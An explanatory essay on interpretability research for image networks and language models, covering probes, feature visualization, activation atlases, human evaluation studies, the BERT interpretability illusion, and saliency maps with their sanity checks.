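# What machine vision research shows about how neural networks represent information

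## How image networks work and what it means to represent something

Machine vision is the branch of computing that builds systems to recognize what an image shows. Since 2012 its leading systems have been artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an automatic procedure changes the weights slightly after each batch of example images to bring the network's output closer to the correct labels. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers inside the network should stand for, and the finished network doesn't come with an explanation of them. Interpretability research tries to work out what they stand for. Much of its early work studied networks that classify photographs, and researchers have since applied its ideas to language models, the networks behind chatbots, with mixed results.

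A network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a *neuron*, multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. In most image networks that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 has the activation 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A second neuron, with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a sum of about −3.02, which ReLU replaces with 0. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU between them, stacked layers could compute no more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

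### Convolution, channels and depth

A grey image enters the network as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional layer passes a small block of weights, a *filter*, over this grid and does the same sum at every position. Take a filter of 3 by 3 weights and a strip of image that is dark on the left and bright on the right:

$$
\text{filter}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad
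\text{strip}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&2&8&8&8\\2&2&2&8&8&8\\2&2&2&8&8&8\end{pmatrix}
$$

Over the leftmost three columns, the left side of the filter contributes 3 × (−2) = −6 and the right side +6, which sum to 0. One step to the right, the filter covers columns of 2, 2 and 8, and the sum is −6 + 24 = 18. The next step also gives 18, and the last, over uniform brightness, gives 0. The outputs are therefore 0, 18, 18, 0, so the filter responds where brightness rises from left to right. A horizontal edge gives 0 because the left and right columns under the filter are identical. If the strip is mirrored, the sums are 0, −18, −18, 0, and ReLU sets the negative values to 0. The layer needs another filter with the signs reversed to detect that edge.

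The grid of outputs from one filter is a *channel*. Most interpretability papers call the whole channel a neuron because a single set of weights produces it, though Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use the word for one position within the channel. A layer has many channels, and each filter in the next layer takes input from all of them. Filters in deeper layers also depend on larger areas of the image. A 3 by 3 filter on top of another 3 by 3 layer depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, increase the area further. A neuron in an upper layer can therefore combine edges from lower layers into a corner, or corners and textures into part of an animal. Researchers who trace such a combination weight by weight call it a circuit.

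Researchers have focused mostly on two convolutional networks, AlexNet and InceptionV1. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, which has about 60 million weights. It won the 2012 ImageNet contest, a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, won in 2014. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) reported in *Going deeper with convolutions* that it has one twelfth as many weights as AlexNet. It is 22 layers deep and applies ReLU after every convolution. Its first layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, and since each pixel has three colour values, each filter has 147 weights. In later layers, the network applies filters of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 side by side and joins their channels. The grid shrinks from 112 by 112 positions to 7 by 7, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 1,024.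 The network then averages each channel over its positions, and a last layer turns the 1,024 averages into scores for the 1,000 categories.

### Transformers, for text and for images

Language models use a different design, the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced for translation. The program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running total the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

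Each layer has two parts. The first, *attention*, moves information between tokens. It multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, and a function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. With the scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token then receives 67% of the first value vector, 24% of the second and 9% of the third. In matrix form,

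$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key; the division keeps long keys from producing very large scores. A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream after one more matrix multiplication.

The other part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a wider layer of neurons, applies a function much like ReLU, and shrinks the result back to the width of the stream. The neurons in this wider layer are usually what people mean by a language model's neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a large number of neurons have to pass information through comparatively few numbers.

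The ReLU-like function acts on each MLP neuron individually, which gives researchers some reason to ask what a single neuron represents. Nothing comparable happens in the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream's whole coordinate system, rotate the surrounding weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves exactly the same. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the 300th number in the stream to mean anything by itself.

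A *vision transformer* applies this design to pictures. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image into square patches and treated each patch as a token in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A 224 by 224 pixel picture, cut into 16 by 16 patches, becomes a sequence of 196 tokens. Each patch holds 768 colour values, which a learned matrix converts into a token vector, and another learned vector marks the patch's position. The attention and MLP layers that follow are of the same kind as in a language model. The network differs in small ways. It has an extra token whose final vector is used to classify the image, and each patch can use information from every other patch, while each token in a text generator can use information only from earlier tokens.

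Unlike a convolutional network, the vision transformer has no built-in information about which parts of an image are close together. It has to learn from examples which patches are next to each other, and this takes a lot of data. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, without strong regularization (measures against memorizing the training set), it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. The best version, trained first on 303 million images, reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. The vision transformer is a useful middle case when something appears in a convolutional network but not in a language model, because it can help show whether the architecture or the kind of data accounts for the difference.

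### Representations, probes and interventions

A layer's activations for a given input form a vector, and a *representation* is the pattern in that vector that carries information about the input. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes and that later layers can use, such as an edge at a certain angle, the presence of fur, or the past tense of a verb. A network can encode a feature in a single neuron or as a *direction*, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. For example, if a direction gives neuron A a weight of 0.6 and neuron B a weight of 0.8, an input that produces activations of 3 and 1 scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along it, a value that can't be calculated from either neuron alone. *Talking Heads* describes a case in the language model GPT-2 in which earlier layers write information into a subspace of the residual stream spanned by a few directions,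 and later layers read it.

To test for a feature, researchers often train a *probe*. They freeze the network, record its activations on many labelled inputs, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a form simple enough for the probe to extract, but the network may not use it. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) demonstrates this with an untrained AlexNet, whose weights were random. Hermann and Lampinen generated images of simple shapes in various textures and colours, and trained linear probes to name each property from seven options, so guessing would succeed 14.3% of the time. From the network's last convolutional layer, the probe identified colour perfectly. The network had no task to use colour for, but its random filters had preserved the colour information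 in the pixels.

When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify one property, a probe recovered the irrelevant properties less accurately than before training, but still better than chance.

The same thing happens with text. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. In one of these networks, a probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% in a network trained on the same number of mixed-tense pairs. Chance was 50%. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that training started with. When the same type of network started with random word vectors and was trained on the full set of pairs, the probe's accuracy was only about 61%. A probe's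 score therefore means little without the score of the same probe on a network that could not have needed the information. The networks in this study were older designs, not transformers, but this point does not depend on the architecture.

An *intervention* tests more directly whether a network uses the information it represents. The experimenter changes an activation or a weight, leaves the rest alone, and observes the output. Feucht and Bau describe a scene-classification network with a unit that responds to snow. Setting that unit to zero reduced accuracy on the category "ski resort" by 9 to 10%, an effect that a probe could not have established. The result does not fully explain the unit, which may also contribute to other categories, and setting a unit to zero can put a network into a state that no real photograph would produce.

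### Why interpretation began with images

Part of the reason is that machine learning in 2020 still mostly meant computer vision, as Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in their paper *Mechanistic?*. At one of the main conferences that year, more than three times as many papers cited the leading vision conference as cited any computational linguistics conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe also point out, correcting a common version of the history, that language researchers had been probing their own networks since about 2016. The attempt to reverse-engineer a network from its neurons and weights did start with images. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" for this work, which turned to language models in 2021.

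Images also have technical advantages. Brightness is continuous, so a pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.51, and calculus gives the effect of that small change on any chosen neuron. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan proposed using this to search for the image $x^*$ that activates a neuron most:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(\theta,x),$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and the condition on $x$ stops the search from simply turning up the contrast. Start from noise, nudge every pixel in the direction that raises $h$, and repeat. Text does not allow this, because no token lies one percent of the way from "river" to "bridge". Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, blame this discreteness for the method's failure to carry over, and *ContextBench* (2025) gives the same explanation. One can search by swapping whole tokens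 instead, but according to *ADAPT* (2026) the standard algorithm for that usually returns gibberish, a jumble of languages, scripts and punctuation.

Then there is the matter of checking. A person can look over a sheet of fifty photographs that excite a neuron and see within seconds that they all contain wheels. Fifty text excerpts take minutes to read, and what they share might be a topic, a grammatical construction or the word that comes next. Visual hypotheses are also cheap to test with made-up stimuli: *Curve detectors* recommends curves as an object of study partly because artificial ones are so easy to generate. (A quick judgement can of course be a wrong one.)

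Finally, researchers could compare networks with findings from neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in the visual cortex of cats respond to an edge or bar at one particular angle. Neuroscientists later described such cells with a mathematical function called the Gabor filter, which looks like a patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its border. Many filters in AlexNet's first layer had this form, and others picked out contrasts of colour, though nobody had designed them to do so. InceptionV1's first layer consists mostly of the same two types, though they are somewhat messier. Its Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs, as the mirrored strip above suggests, and neurons in the next layer combine both members of a pair to respond to an edge whichever side is bright. The cortex has similar cells, called complex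 cells. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) adds that curve detectors were also known in animals before anyone found them in a network.

The resemblance is good evidence that a trained network can contain neurons whose function can be described, but weaker evidence about the rest of the network. The first layer works directly on pixels, so a filter's weights can be displayed as a small picture, and edges are about the simplest regularity in natural images. Many neurons in deeper layers are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. One explanation, the *superposition* hypothesis, is that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. It is therefore unclear whether a network stores information in single neurons, in directions, or in some other arrangement. An answer found in image networks also may not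 hold for language models, where the residual stream has no preferred axes and a researcher cannot see at a glance what a unit responds to.

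## Synthetic images that excite a neuron, and how much they explain

*Feature visualization* is the search for an image that strongly activates a neuron. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues used it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) to compare what different networks had learned. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, reports that Erhan and colleagues applied it to networks trained without labels. Most later studies use the version described in *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, which also includes pictures for every channel of InceptionV1. Many of the pictures contain recognizable fur, eyes, balls and curves, but researchers only began to test in 2020 whether such pictures help people predict what a neuron will do.

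### How the optimization works

Many later versions of the search subtract a penalty from the activation:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x}\,\bigl[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\bigr].$$

Here $x$ is the image and $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation, usually averaged over all positions of the channel. $R(x)$ is a penalty on unnatural images, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Without the penalty, this is the problem that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune call activation maximization in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). One step of the search, which begins with noise, turns the image $x_t$ into

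$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x\bigl[a(x_t)-\lambda R(x_t)\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. For a neuron in the first layer the outcome is easy to predict. Its activation is a weighted sum of pixels, so (as long as the sum is positive) the gradient is just the filter itself, and each step adds a little more of the filter to the noise. In deeper layers the gradient depends on the current image, and the program has to recompute it every time.

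Without a penalty, the image produced for a deep neuron is mostly noise, full of fine, regular patterns that activate the neuron strongly but appear in no photograph. Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. The architecture seems to be part of the cause. Suppose a layer moves a three-pixel filter along a row two pixels at a time. The filter covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 each affect two outputs while pixel 4 affects only one. Other things being equal, every second pixel gets a larger gradient. Pooling has a similar effect, because it passes on only the largest value in each neighbourhood. The gradient therefore has a checkerboard pattern that has little to do with what the neuron detects, and this pattern builds up in the image over thousands of steps.

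One remedy is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels. If the penalty $R$ is the sum of the squared differences, the alternating strip 2, 8, 2, 8 has $R$ = 36 + 36 + 36 = 108, while the sharp edge 2, 2, 8, 8 has $R$ = 36. But the gradual ramp 2, 4, 6, 8 has $R$ = 12, so the penalty also blurs real edges.

Random transformations do less damage. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image by small random amounts. Moving a checkerboard by one pixel puts its bright squares where the dark ones were, which largely cancels its effect on the neuron. A picture of an eye still looks like an eye after the same shift. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

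Olah and colleagues also changed the variables of the search. Any image is a sum of waves, some coarse and some fine, and in the Fourier parameterization the program adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels. In photographs the fine waves are much weaker than the coarse ones, so the program multiplies each adjustable number $z_k$ by a scale $s_k$ that matches the typical strength of wave $k$. Each step of plain gradient ascent then changes the wave in the image by an amount proportional to $s_k^2$, so a fine wave with one tenth the scale of a coarse one grows a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. A similar correction removes the correlation between colours. The pictures came out looking much better, even though the change of variables leaves the best possible image the same. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also steers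 it to different solutions.

A single optimized image can mislead in another way, by showing only one of the things that excite the neuron. To get several different ones, the program optimizes a batch together and adds a *diversity term*. For each image it computes a table $G$, whose entry $G_{ij}$ is the product of the activations of channels $i$ and $j$, summed over all positions. The table records which channels respond together but not where, which makes it a rough description of texture. The diversity term is then

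$$C=-\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\|\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\|\,\|\operatorname{vec}(G_b)\|},$$

where $\operatorname{vec}$ writes a table out as one long vector. $C$ rises as the images grow less alike. For one InceptionV1 neuron, the simple search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. The varied batch included pictures with no eyes at all, which suggested that the neuron responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs that activate it bore this out, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another neuron's batch contained cats, foxes and cars, and no single description fits all three. The term has its own side effects, because the pressure to differ can put unrelated details, such as eyes, into a picture.

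The strongest constraint is a generator, a second network that has learned to produce images that look like photographs. The program searches only among images the generator can make. The resulting images look the most realistic, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the generator.

Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* describes how Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce at Harvard use the responses of living neurons in the primate visual system to shape the images that a generative model produces. They do this because a scientist who picks the test pictures by hand may call something a "cat neuron" merely because a cat excited it more than the other pictures in the set did.

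### Activation atlases

Neurons work in combination, and there are far too many combinations to draw. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) drew only those that photographs produce. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded one layer's activations at one random position in each, which gave them a million vectors of up to several hundred numbers. They used an algorithm called UMAP to arrange the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then laid a grid over the map, averaged the vectors in each cell, and used feature visualization to draw an image for each average. They also used gradients to estimate which of ImageNet's 1,000 categories each cell supports. The atlas of a middle layer has regions of animal heads, fur, water, text, people and fruit.

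An atlas can also compare two categories. OpenAI, which built the atlases with Google researchers, used one to compare frying pans and woks. Many of the differences were expected, such as the shape of the pan, but the wok side also had cells resembling noodles. If the network treats noodles as evidence for a wok, adding them to a picture of a frying pan should change its answer. Pasting some into a corner did so 45% of the time. Other patches that people designed after studying an atlas succeeded up to 93% of the time. For example, a patch with a baseball made the network classify a grey whale as a great white shark, apparently because the same detector responded to the ball's red stitching and the shark's teeth and gums.

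Carter and colleagues tested ten such patches on 1,000 training images each. The patches switched the answer to the intended category in about 2 of 5 images, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. As a control, they also pasted in patches of random noise, since any patch might work by covering the original object. Because these tests change the network's input, they are better evidence than a picture that looks like noodles. However, the patches came from selected comparisons in a single network, and Carter and colleagues say that not every comparison yields a working patch. The map also depends on the sample of photographs and the settings of the layout algorithm.

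### Tests on people

Olah and colleagues preferred generated images to photographs because an optimized image should contain only what drives the neuron. Dog eyes nearly always come with dog faces, so a set of photographs can't show which of the two a neuron needs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people can use the information in optimized images. Each participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated one channel of InceptionV1 and nine that weakly activated it. The participant had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activated the channel more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

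The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs on correct trials. Without any references, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. The gap narrowed when they saw only one reference image, with scores of 64% and 73%. People who already knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Scores were only slightly higher for channels that Olah and colleagues had picked as especially clear than for random ones, so selective publication does not explain the result.

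The test may have favoured photographs, because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people want to know how a network behaves on natural images. Still, a participant could succeed by matching general appearance without knowing what in the picture excited the neuron.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which an image's general appearance does not help participants. They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a flat square of 90 by 90 pixels covering a different part. One square lay where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to say which copy activated the neuron more. The 50 crowd workers in each condition scored 67% with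 synthetic images as references, and about the same with photographs, with a mixture of the two, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Without reference images, workers scored 60%.

That leaves seven points that the pictures might explain, and simple rules account for some of them. A program that always chose the copy whose square hid the less varied pixels scored 63%, and so did the rule of choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered. The two lead authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so the workers' scores are probably not due to carelessness. The task may have been hard for any method, since large squares are imprecise and some neurons lose about as much activation from one square as from the other. Still, synthetic images did not beat photographs in the setting where they should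 have.

All of this concerned InceptionV1, a small network by later standards. There was some reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to interpret, since having more neurons might reduce their need to store features in overlapping directions. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first type of test on 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

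With photographs as references, the score was about 80% for every network. None of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs, including the vision transformer, did slightly worse. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers tested both. They helped most in InceptionV1 and in a network trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input. InceptionV1's advantage may come partly from tuning, because researchers had developed the method on that network. However, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the main settings for each network automatically.

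They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by drawing the two test images from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of using the most extreme photographs. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images. I think this is the most damaging of the human results.

 A neuron's highest activations are rare by definition, and a description that fits only those few images leaves out most of its behaviour.

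### What a maximum leaves out

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. A visualization method of this kind finds at best the images with the highest and lowest activation. Suppose someone knows those two images and their activations, and has any rule for predicting the activation on other images. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for every neural network there is another with the same two extreme images on which the rule's largest error is at least

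$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

In the worst case, predicting a neuron's activation from its visualizations is no more accurate than always guessing the midpoint between its highest and lowest activation. Extra knowledge about the function from inputs to activations helps only if it is very restrictive, for example that the activation is a straight-line function of a single number. The theorem's worst case is taken over all possible inputs, including ones that no camera would produce. It rules out a guarantee that visualizations predict activations, but it doesn't show that visualizations of ordinary trained networks are usually wrong.

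The researchers tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They made a synthetic image for each unit in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known category, and compared how these images and photographs activated all the earlier layers. On their scale, a layer scores 1 if the synthetic image of a cat activates it as similarly to cat photographs as other cat photographs do, and 0 if the similarity is no greater than for photographs of unrelated things. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The synthetic image and the photographs thus excite the same final unit through largely different activity in the earlier layers. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat can have unusual colours or edges, but the mismatch extended into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

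Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it, with almost no change in accuracy, so that its visualizations have nothing to do with how its units respond to photographs. They recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them, as with the noodle patch, where researchers got the idea from the atlas and tested it by pasting noodles into photographs.

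### Top-activating passages in text

The method has not transferred easily to transformers. Even for vision transformers, which still take continuous pixels as input, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no generally accepted way to make synthetic images in 2023, so they tested those networks with photographs alone. With text, where tokens are discrete, researchers have mostly used a simpler method. They run a large collection of text through the model, sort the passages by how strongly they activate a neuron, and read the top ones. This makes the interpretation depend on which texts are in the collection. The lack of synthetic inputs may otherwise matter little, since photographs did at least as well as synthetic images in the human tests.

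Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the sentences that most excite a neuron can support a confident label in one collection of text and a different label in another. BERT is a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. It turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as a neuron. They ranked 624,712 sentences from four collections by how strongly they excited each neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, by Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash for example. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

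To see how common this was, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from the top of a neuron's ranking, the top of a random direction's ranking, or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and only 14% of the random draws, so the patterns were real properties of the sentences. However, a neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, and the annotators found patterns about as often for random directions, in 82% of sets.

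Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, distinct enough that a simple linear classifier can usually identify which collection a sentence came from. Within a region, sentences with similar content lie close together. The sentences in a collection that lie furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and to have something in common, even if the direction does not encode what they share. The third cause the researchers name is annotator error.

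Some directions carried information more consistently. The researchers tracked how often particular words appeared as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection of text, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30% of word-neuron pairs. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages.

The study tested the 768 numbers of the residual stream, which has no preferred axes, so there was little reason to expect them to be more interpretable than random directions. It did not test neurons inside an MLP layer, which might behave differently, so the result does not show that neurons in language models are generally meaningless. Olah and colleagues found that random directions in InceptionV1 often looked interpretable too, but less often than single neurons. The warning about the choice of text applies to both residual-stream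 and MLP neurons, because the top passages always depend on which passages were ranked. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating such an analysis on several datasets. This also makes sense for automated explanations, in which a language model reads the top passages and writes the label.

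## Heat maps of important pixels, and the check against random networks

Feature visualization uses gradients to change an image until a neuron responds strongly. Researchers also use gradients to estimate how much each pixel in an unaltered photograph contributed to the network's answer. This is a form of *attribution*, and it usually produces a *saliency map*, a heat map with the same layout as the photograph. The maps often outline the object neatly, which for several years was the main reason to trust them.

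### Gradients and integrated gradients

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* starts from a linear classifier. If the score of a class is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of a pixel's weight tells how much that pixel matters. The score $S_c$ of a deep network is not a weighted sum, but near a given image $I_0$ one can approximate it by one:

$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

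A single backward pass through the network gives every entry of $w$. A colour pixel has three entries, and the map shows the largest of their absolute values. A bright spot therefore marks a pixel where a small change would alter the score a lot. The researchers expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they entered the 2013 ImageNet localization contest with boxes derived from the maps. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had learned only from category labels and never from boxes. The maps clearly contain information about where the object is. (A colour segmentation program did part of the work, spreading the bright spots over the rest of the object.)

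A gradient measures the effect of a small change, and that effect can be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

$$f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x),$$

which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ gets no credit, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Something similar can happen when a network is already certain that it has a picture of a dog, and a little more or less fur makes no difference to the score.

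Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, is to choose a baseline input $x'$, usually a black image, and to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the line from 0 to 2 passes through the points $2\alpha$. The slope of $f$ is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the integral is ½. The attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in $f$. With many inputs, the attributions always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called *completeness*. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

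An attribution depends on the baseline and on the path from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of 0 however much it affects the network's output, because $x_i-x'_i=0$. The function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), shows the effect of the path. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit. Another method, based on Shapley values, switches the inputs on one at a time, averages over every possible order and gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They argued from axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty network or from the effects of unnatural test images.

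Grad-CAM, another popular method, computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel of the last convolutional layer and averages it over all positions to get one weight per channel. It then takes the weighted sum of the channels and keeps only the positive values, which gives a coarse map of regions instead of pixels.

### The same map from an untrained network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that don't require knowing the correct map. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputed the map after each step. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. If a map explains what a network has learned,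 both procedures should change it greatly.

Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed when layers were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed nearly the same no matter how many layers were random. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, which produces unusually crisp pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by the Grad-CAM map, also failed this test. In the label test, the guided maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

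Integrated gradients gave an intermediate result. In Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, the bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero. The result for Grad-CAM also depends on the measure used. By one measure of visual similarity, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the guided maps did.

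An untrained network can produce a recognizable bird because convolution and ReLU pick out edges even when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. A small case makes the reason visible. Let the filter have the arbitrary weights 0.5, −1 and 0.3, and pass it over the strip 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8. The four outputs are −0.4, 1.4, −4.6 and −1.6, and ReLU keeps only the second. The network's score is therefore 0.5 times pixel 2, minus pixel 3, plus 0.3 times pixel 4, and the gradients for the six pixels are

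$$0,\quad 0.5,\quad -1,\quad 0.3,\quad 0,\quad 0.$$

Only the pixels around the edge stand out. With other weights, the outputs over the uniform areas might be positive, but then every pixel deep inside such an area would have the same gradient, and the map would be flat there. Deep networks may behave this way for the same reason, but that is a conjecture. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input can also reproduce the picture for another reason. A digit on a black background keeps its shape even when its pixels are multiplied by random numbers, because the background remains zero.

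Viewers find such a map persuasive because it highlights the bird's outline, where they expect the evidence for "bird" to be. The object in a typical ImageNet photograph is large, central and sharply outlined, so an edge detector, which uses no neural network, highlights much the same pixels as a good explanation would.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the comparison with random networks can mislead. When an image contains only one digit, a map that highlights the digit may be correct for both the trained network and the random one, in which case the method can't be judged by how similar the maps are. They designed tasks in which the right answer lies in only part of the image. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged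 to a fixed group of five categories. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. So guided maps do depend on the weights in at least some tasks, although the evidence consists of example maps, which have misled people before.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when layers are randomized. Pure noise would rank highest, since two noise maps have nothing in common, and gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy. Even an accurate map should stay partly the same. If the lower layers do not respond to the empty surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it, trained or random, so the lake should be blank in both maps. Channels with large activations will probably also still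 contribute most to the output after the layers above them are randomized. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomizing a skipped layer may hardly change the output.

Binder and colleagues then tried a different test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They blurred the 30 regions that a map rated highest and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did much better here than the plain gradient or integrated gradients. One problem with this test is that blurring creates images unlike those in the training data. Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the randomization test but recommend the test only as a pass-or-fail check. They also point to an earlier finding that integrated gradients passes the randomization test when the signs of its values are kept.

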